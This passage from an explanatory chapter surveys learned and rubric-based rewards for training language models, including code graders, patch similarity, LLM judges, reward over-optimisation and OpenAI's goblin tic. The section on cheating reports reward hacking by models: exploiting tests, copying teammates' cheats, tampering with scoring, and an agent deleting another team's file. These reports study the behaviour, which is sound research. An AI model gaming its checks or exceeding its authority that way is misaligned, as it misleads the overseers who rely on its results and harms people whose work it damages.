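Learned rewards for code can also predict correctness when no tests are available, or rank attempts with equal test scores. Zeng and colleagues trained a scalar reward model to do this. They sampled 16 programs for each question, ran the tests, and formed pairs in which the better program passed more than 80% of the tests and beat the other by more than 40 percentage points. They excluded programs that passed no tests, because a missing package or a small syntax error often caused the failure. They fitted the model to the resulting pairs, about 300,000 in total, with the Bradley–Terry formula.

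The reward model was useful for choosing among finished programs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 40.9 on a group of coding benchmarks when it wrote one program per problem. When the 7-billion-parameter reward model chose one of 16 programs, the average rose to 47.7, while the best of three general-purpose reward models reached only 42.5. The quality of the tests mattered again, as a reward model trained on unfiltered tests reached 45.2. With 64 programs to choose from, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3, although always choosing the best program would have scored 72.3.

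The learned reward model did less well than the tests as a training reward. Zeng and colleagues trained three policies with each reward and measured their average scores on the same benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with the reward model | Trained with all-or-nothing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
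| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The reward model worked slightly better for the first policy, but tests worked better for the other two, especially the base model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited the reward model. All three policies are Qwen models, and some Qwen models improved in mathematics even with random rewards, so the differences between the two rewards are more informative than the gains over the starting scores. Those differences are small for two of the policies.

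### Similarity to the human patch

Many projects are difficult to run automatically, which rules out tests as a reward. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided running code altogether. They collected code changes from GitHub, a site where developers share and review software, and selected changes that fixed a reported bug. The policy received the bug report and the relevant files and wrote a patch. If its format was wrong, the reward was −1. Otherwise, the reward was the textual similarity between the policy's patch and the one the project had accepted, computed by a standard function in the Python language:

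similarity = 2M / T

The similarity score is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in matching passages and T is the total length of the two texts. This reward is rule-based, but it measures resemblance to the human fix instead of correctness. Suppose the human fix contains the condition "x > 10". A policy that writes "x >= 10" scores 12/13, or 0.92, for that fragment, although it gives the wrong result when x is 10. A policy that writes "10 < x", which is equivalent to the human version, scores 4/12, or 0.33. In a real patch, the surrounding text makes such differences smaller. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage the policy from exploring different fixes that work equally well.

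Training with this reward nevertheless raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's success on SWE-bench Verified from 5.4% to 34.8% when the model received the right files and wrote a single patch. Much of the gain came from learning the required format, since only 12.2% of the original model's patches followed it. A better comparison is with a copy of the model that learned to imitate worked solutions to the same kind of problem. This copy used the right format slightly more often than the reward-trained model but solved only 29.6% of the problems. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 only when a patch exactly matched the human one. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training because developers can write the same fix in many ways, and the resulting model was worse at repairs.

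Other researchers found text similarity less useful. According to *Satori-SWE* (2025), training on it reduced syntax errors but did not improve reasoning, and a learned reward model worked better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared text similarity with scores from Kimi-Dev-72B, a coding model prompted to judge whether two patches have the same meaning. The model's scores led to better repairs. Text similarity was particularly unreliable below 0.5, where a different but valid solution is likely to fall, while the model's judgments remained useful even for patches that looked very different.

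### Judging a change without running it

A learned grader can also assess a repair without a human-written patch. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM to read the full record of an agent's work on a bug, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the final patch. The grader answers "yes" or "no" to whether the agent fixed the bug. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two answers, so it lies between 0 and 1. Because these records are long, a grader limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of them, compared with 99.5% for one limited to 128,000.

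The researchers found that how well a grader chose among finished attempts was a poor guide to how useful it was in training. Two early versions raised a model's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points when used to pick the best of several attempts. When used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse.

The collapse makes sense because selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training uses every attempt's score. The worse grader often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. It was also poorly calibrated, meaning its scores did not match the actual chance of success. About 90% of the attempts that a well-calibrated grader scores at 0.9 are correct. The better grader's calibration error was a third of the worse grader's. A grader trained on 500 examples had seven times the calibration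 error of one trained on 100,000.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added the learned score s to a reward from tests:

1 + s if the patch passes the tests

0 + s if the agent finishes but the patch fails

−0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

A patch that passes the tests with a learned score of s = 0.3 earns 1.3, while one that fails with s = 0.9 earns 0.9. The learned score can rank attempts with the same test result, but it can't rank a failed attempt above a successful one. The same is true in HERO, which combined a rule with a reward model for mathematics.

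The combined reward produced a model that solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. On four other coding benchmarks, the average was 27.7% for the combination, 25.9% for SWE-RM alone and 25.5% for tests alone. A badly calibrated grader with similar selection ability led to an average of 14.5%. The policy trained with SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first but then fell behind the one trained with the combined reward. The researchers attribute this to errors in the learned scores.

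SWE-RM's training labels came from tests, so it can learn the tests' mistakes. The same is true of R4P, the grader in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025), which reasons about patches before judging them. Its training set contained six patches for each of 2,438 bugs, with every patch labelled right or wrong by tests. R4P judges several patches together, and its reward is the share of its judgments that match the labels. It is intended for bugs with few or no tests, where errors would be hardest to notice.

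### Cheating on tests

A policy can also raise its reward by interfering with the tests or writing code that passes them without doing the task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a model in training found two exploits that worked in nearly all of its training environments, until staff noticed and fixed the flaws.

Training a model on one kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Anthropic, on its Alignment Science Blog, describes experiments with a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the given tests. The model then learns to cheat when asked and is less likely to pick up cheating as a general habit. Anthropic cites related work in which this method prevented emergent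 misalignment, and other work in which it reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's own experiments, however, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and it was hard to predict which prompts would work best.

Cheating can also spread between models after training has ended. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, so a developer who catches a cheat also has to keep other agents from seeing it. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier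 seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

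These scenarios cover ordinary agent tasks, not only programming, and include several kinds of cheating. Some agents tampered with the scoring, while others reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose or exceeded their authority. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates are for finished models, so they don't show how often each model exploited its rewards in training. But the low rates among the top models show that strong agents don't have to cheat often.

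Running a program shows what it does on a given input. Developers still have to choose the inputs and expected results, and keep the policy from changing them.

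## Rewards for tasks with no answer key

Research reports, medical advice, business analyses and stories have no expected output for a program to check them against, and two very different responses to the same request can both be good. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such requests make up 56.4% of what people ask of language models.

Developers can score responses to tasks with no answer key using a scalar reward model fitted to comparisons, or they can prompt a general-purpose model to rate each response from 1 to 10. Both methods produce a single number with no reasons given. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models fitted to preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, like a teacher's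 marking scheme. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational assessment and stress that an evaluator should be able to check each criterion independently.

### From criteria to a reward

Someone first has to write the criteria. Chen and colleagues say writers can draw them from the request itself, mistakes in earlier responses, or professional standards such as legal statutes. Experts can do this work, but language models do much of it. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o a question and a reference answer and asked for a rubric specific to that question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

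A judge, usually a prompted language model, then reads the question and the response and marks each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A program combines the marks into a weighted average:

s = Σw_k a_k / Σw_k

Here a_k is the mark for criterion k, w_k is its weight, and Σ sums over all criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has. Fixed code does the averaging, but a neural network gives the marks, so this is a learned reward. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a key, and code checks the match, the formula gives the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

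One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents to correct the whole deficit, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria, with their original weights, to four invented responses.

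| Criterion | Weight | A: complete answer | B: recommends all 780 | C: brief and safe | D: vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 17/17 = 1 | 12/17 = 0.71 | 9/17 = 0.53 | 0 |
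| Advantage in GRPO | | 1.21 | 0.40 | −0.08 | −1.54 |

Response B explains the usual caution but recommends the full dose because the case is severe. That dose is five times the one in the reference answer. B still scores higher than C, which gives the safe dose and the reason for it, so training would reinforce B and slightly discourage C. C would score higher than B only if the dose criterion had a weight above 8.

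A rubric also doesn't penalize errors its writer didn't foresee. If response C also told the patient to stop taking a necessary medicine, it would still score 0.53.

One remedy is to make some criteria compulsory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. Response B would then earn nothing, but so would C, because this rubric also labels the formula as essential. The rule works only if the rubric's writer reserves that label for criteria that every good response must meet.

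Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. The judge can then let a dangerous dose outweigh everything else, but developers can no longer trace a low score to a particular criterion.

### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested both ways of using a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, with 16 responses to each question. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses, without training it for the task. Marking every criterion separately takes about 120 judgments per question, while giving each response one overall score takes 16.

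Training on an overall score guided by a rubric gave the best results. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was 7%. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

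In a further experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

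Much of the improvement over plain rating came from the reference answer, which raised the score to 31.7 without any rubric. Turning the reference into explicit criteria added another 4.2 points. The importance labels mattered less than the range of criteria. In a separate comparison, using only essential criteria gave 34.9%, the full rubric 37.2%, and the full rubric without importance labels 38.8%. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes another model will make.

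GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also scored the trained models on HealthBench, so part of the gain may reflect this judge's biases. The model trained on plain ratings had the same judge, but only the rubric-trained models were trained on the checklist format that HealthBench uses. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem because its answers are letters, which can be checked without a judge.

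Rubrics may also help weaker judges. In a test on medical questions, replacing plain ratings with rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% when the judge was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score barely changed, from 24.9% to 25.0%.

### Judges that write before they score

A judge can also write its own criteria while it grades. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that reads the request and the responses and writes principles for judging them. It then critiques each response against those principles and gives each one a score from 1 to 10.

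Models judged more accurately when the principles they wrote were filtered than when they were only asked to write them. On a set of difficult comparisons between chat responses, GPT-4o chose correctly 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. For Gemma-2-27B, the three figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%.

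Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles for judging responses. They started with supervised training on sampled judgments that agreed with known preferences. They then used GRPO with a fixed rule that gave the judge +1 if its highest score went to the response labelled best and −1 otherwise. Aggarwal and colleagues trained their mathematics judges similarly.

Writing before scoring also makes repeated judgments useful. A scalar reward model gives the same response the same number every time, while DeepSeek-GRM may write different principles on each run and so give different scores. The system adds up the scores, so a response with 7, 7 and 8 beats one with 7, 8 and 6 by 22 to 21, even though they tie on the first run. A second network, the meta reward model, estimates which judgments are sound, and the system counts only the half it rates highest.

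The researchers measured how often the judges agreed with the labels in four sets of comparisons. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 with one judgment and 67.5 when trained without principles. Its average rose to 71.0 with 32 judgments, and to 72.8 when the meta reward model filtered them. GPT-4o averaged 71.3, and a scalar model built on the same base as DeepSeek-GRM averaged 68.6. But on comparisons where one response was objectively correct, the scalar model scored 66.7, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 even with 32 filtered judgments.

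These labels did not come from DeepSeek-GRM itself. However, Liu and colleagues left its use as a training reward to future research. Being a good judge may not make it a good training reward, since Shum and colleagues found that two code graders that were about equally good at choosing the best attempt had opposite effects in training. The computation required is another obstacle, because judging 16 responses one at a time, 32 times each, would take 512 judgments per question.

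### One network as policy and judge

DeepSeek trained R1 for helpfulness with a separate scalar reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes using the policy network itself as a generative reward model, with rubrics prepared for the training tasks. Reinforcement learning improves the network at both responding and judging. Tasks that are easy to check are still scored with rules or tests. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the scoring is highly robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but gives no figures alongside these claims.

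Moonshot AI had already used self-judging for Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025. *Kimi K2* describes how the model acts as its own critic and gives rubric-based feedback on tasks such as writing research reports. The critic compares responses in pairs, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). Moonshot still scored mathematics and code with known solutions or unit tests, as *Born To Be Agentic* explains. It also kept updating the critic with rollouts on checkable tasks, which ties the critic's judgments to results that can be verified outside the model. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) notes that reward hacking had spoiled most earlier attempts to have language models grade qualities such as good writing.

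The main argument for using one network as both policy and judge is that the judge can improve along with the policy. In *Math-Shepherd*, a fixed process reward model became less useful once the policy had grown stronger. Using one network also lets developers avoid running a second large model during training.

Judging may also be easier than writing, which would let a model learn from its own judgments. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

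The main argument against using one network as both policy and judge is that both will make the same mistakes. A network that wrongly treats 780 milliequivalents as a safe dose will both recommend it and mark it correct. Models can also grade their own work too leniently, as DeepSeekMath-V2's policy did with its proofs. Aggarwal and colleagues' method worked only when the judge was considerably stronger than the policy, which is impossible if they are the same network.

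Training the judge and the policy together also makes the reward hard to interpret, because a rising score can mean better responses or more lenient scoring. Human annotations and checkable tasks can reveal which, but only for the kinds of work they cover. A judge that stays accurate on mathematics could still start scoring research reports too highly. Self-judging therefore seems most justified for pairwise comparisons, where scoring every response more leniently has no effect, and least justified for facts the network hasn't learned.

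### Training the judge and the rubric writer

Yu and colleagues trained a separate judge for questions about images. Several leading models scored sample responses, and the researchers took the median score for each criterion. Fixed code then rewarded the judge for matching these scores and using the required format. The judge was right on 95.0% of the criteria in a held-out test, but its training would have included any mistake that most of the leading models shared.

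Yu and colleagues also rely on the judge's own assessment as little as possible. If a question asks what time a clock shows, the judge only copies the time from the response, and code compares it with the correct time. The judge isn't given the correct time at this stage, so it can't copy that instead. It is never given the image either, so it can't fill in anything the response left out. The judge still gives a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criteria that require an understanding of meaning.

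Some criteria produce scores that are too close together to influence the total. When a model transcribes text from an image, a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. If every response in a group scores above a set threshold, the program stretches the scores to span 0.5 to 1, so 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on each of three collections of questions. With the rubrics, the model averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 tests, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when the reward depended only on the final answer. Rules scored the fixed-form test answers and GPT-4o-mini scored the rest, so the gains don't depend on the training judge's scores. But the gains are small, and the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 15 tests, which inflates the results for both methods.

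Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train the rubric writer as well as the judge in *RUBRIC-ARROW*. With yes-or-no marks, four equally weighted criteria allow only five possible scores, so many of the 16 responses in a group would tie. To address this, they first replace each mark with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A confident verdict (0.95 and 0.05) then counts as 0.90, while a doubtful one (0.55 and 0.45) counts as 0.10.

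Both the writer and the judge start from Qwen3-8B. After a short period of supervised training, they learn from pairs of responses with a known preference:

1. The writer stays fixed while the judge trains. The judge marks each response several times and earns a reward whenever a score for the preferred response is higher than the other response's average, or a score for the other response is lower than the preferred one's average.
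2. The judge then stays fixed while the writer trains. The writer sees only the request and earns a reward if its rubric leads the judge to rank the preferred response higher. It loses some reward if the rubric is long or repetitive.

The two steps alternate. Comparing a score with an average makes the judge's training less noisy. Under Jiang and colleagues' assumptions, if the true gap between two responses equals the standard deviation of the judge's scores, a single comparison ranks them correctly 76% of the time. Comparing with the average of four scores raises this to 81%.

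They report an improvement of 3.0% over strong alternatives. Their tests also show that an untrained combination of rubric writer and judge can be unreliable. When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored responses one at a time, the average over ten tests of judgment was 42.1. The average was 71.3 when the judge compared responses in pairs. Ties probably explain much of this gap.

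This training is weak because a preference label doesn't give a reason. If people in the data often chose longer responses, a rubric that rewards length would earn its writer a high reward. Some tests of the resulting policies, including AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, use other language models as judges, and these may also prefer longer responses.

### Adding criteria during training

A policy can learn to satisfy a fixed rubric without producing better work. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write stories and scored them with a fixed rubric, the model's reward kept rising towards the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve.

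Their alternative starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in a group two at a time, and a story's score on a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. Suppose four criteria are active and there are eight stories. A story that beats 5 of the other 7 on the newest criterion, and 4, 3 and 6 on the older ones, earns

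½ × 5/7 + ⅙ × (4/7 + 3/7 + 6/7) = 0.67

Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the group's average score is always 0.5, and the policy can't raise every story to the maximum score the way it can with a fixed rubric. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons per criterion.

Qwen3-4B kept improving for more than 1,000 steps when trained this way. In one fiction test, GPT-5.2 chose the new model's stories over the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. On another writing test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3. Human readers preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The human result is better evidence than most in this area because it doesn't depend on the judgment of the training judge or any other language model.

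### Criteria from a small number of expert judgments

HealthBench contains about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, which few developers could afford to commission. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at Vanguard, an investment company, needed only about 100 graded examples when they trained a model to rewrite users' questions as search queries (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*).

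The experts graded each rewritten query and explained their marks. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria: whether the query keeps the user's intention, keeps important names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. A prompted judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the researchers checked that the rubric's scores ranked good and bad queries as the experts did.

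The training reward combined the rubric with a score for finding the right passages. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward, so many more questions contributed to training. The share of searches that found an answer in the top three results, a measure that doesn't depend on a judge, rose by up to 6%. But the new reward also scored search results more finely than the right-or-wrong reward, so the experts' criteria may not account for the whole gain. The questions came from a general-knowledge collection, so the result also provides little evidence about financial advice.

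### Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

Developers would have less need for rubrics if training on mathematics also made a model better at writing reports. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions. They varied the training questions and the reward separately, because earlier comparisons had usually changed both together.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on sets of 5,000 prompts, which were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either an answer check or an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model that never saw a reference answer. All other settings stayed almost the same. The last two columns below show how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of a comparison model.

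| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check by rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Answer check by a trained model | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
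| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the difficult AIME problems. Mathematics training produced 71% of chat training's gain on Arena-Hard, but only 45% of its gain on AlpacaEval 2. More checkable data may not close this gap, since General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

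Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the open-ended tests, and a different model supplied the rewards. Both score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, so the tests resemble the chat reward more than they resemble an answer check. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the order stayed the same, but the lead of chat training over mathematics training shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard.

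The gains in mathematics call for more caution, because even random rewards have improved some Qwen models. None of the main runs used a random reward for comparison, so some of the apparent transfer from chat may be ability that almost any training would have brought out. One sign of real transfer is that the share of MATH-500 problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training, so the gain was not just better formatting. The researchers also report the same overall pattern with a Llama model. All of these models were small and answered in at most 3,072 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often use.

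Combining the two kinds of training worked well, though the order mattered. Training first on mathematics with answer checks and then on chat with the reward model gave the best MATH-500 score, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3. But the AlpacaEval 2 score from this order was 48.8, well below the 61.2 from chat training alone.

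## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised

Yin and colleagues' chat training used a reward model that estimates what people will like. Such a model is usually but not always right, and a policy trained against it for long enough learns to produce responses that the model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Researchers need a second, more trustworthy measure of quality throughout training to observe this, and collecting human judgments that often is expensive.

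### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then trained a GPT-3 policy to raise a proxy's score and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

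In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at

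d = exp(α/β − 1)

and at that point the gain equals βd. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4, values chosen only for illustration. The peak is then at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.48.

| Distance d | KL divergence, d² | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The proxy's score keeps rising across the whole range, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell when the peak has passed. Larger proxies had a smaller β. If β fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in this example, the peak would move to a distance of 10.3 and the best gain would rise from 1.79 to 3.09.

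Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n selection, which keeps the response with the highest proxy score out of n. The gold score again rose and then fell, but along a slightly different curve, d(α − βd). They chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they later tested n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy leaving the range of responses on which the proxy was reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and that quality accounts for three quarters of the score's variance. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 3 points above average in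 true quality, so selecting for higher proxy scores still raises expected quality.

One test question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. Single questions don't follow the averaged curve, however. Among 30,000 responses, the proxy's top choice was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure the damage they cause.

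### How far more data helps

More comparisons made the proxies harder to exploit, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K exceeds about log M, the policy has used all the information about quality that the comparisons contain, and moving it further only risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

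The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can't help a policy do better than pick the best of those. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 20,000 random responses is at most about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 200,000 at most about 4.9. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the limit by about 11%, even if all of them are relevant to the prompt.

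Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. But they optimised by best-of-n selection or by reweighting a chat model's responses, not by reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. This matters because the KL divergence of a rollout adds up over its tokens. A reasoning model that differs from its starting point by only 0.002 per token reaches a total divergence of 20 after 10,000 tokens, and much of that may be unrelated to the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be applied to another.

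Studies of reasoning models in 2025 and 2026 found the same split between score and quality, but it was often much more sudden. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a verifier's reward jumped while the answers got worse, and in Cheng and colleagues' work, training on summed step rewards ruined a policy within 25 updates. A smooth curve fits a proxy whose errors grow gradually as the policy moves away from its starting point, but when a grader gives full marks for one short trick, the reward shoots up as soon as the policy finds it.

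### DeepSeek's helpfulness reward

DeepSeek ran into over-optimisation while training R1 with a learned helpfulness reward. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek's researchers blame systematic biases in the reward model, but don't describe what the responses looked like.

One possible cause, which DeepSeek doesn't propose itself, is that the helpfulness model may have scored responses longer than any it was trained on. DeepSeek trained it on texts of up to 8,192 tokens but set no limit on the length of the texts it scored during reinforcement learning.

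The result also differs slightly from the one Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward wasn't meant to capture programming skill. The decline in that skill therefore doesn't prove that the responses became less helpful, but it does show that a reward for pleasing answers can damage reasoning ability, which is a serious problem for a reasoning model.

### OpenAI's goblins

In DeepSeek's case a test score fell, but some biases don't change any test score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that took months to trace.

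In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response thus had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average across responses in all other styles combined.

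The instructions explained only part of this. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Nobody had intended this. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and a metaphor with a goblin in it presumably counted as playful.

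OpenAI calls this a "reward signal" and doesn't say what kind of grader produced it. Playfulness is hard to measure with fixed code, so a trained reward model or a prompted judge seems likely, but that is a guess.

Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The same weights produce every style, and reinforcement learning does not confine a learned behaviour to the prompts on which it was rewarded. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised training, so a tic rewarded in one round becomes part of the training data for the next. The supervised data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

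OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

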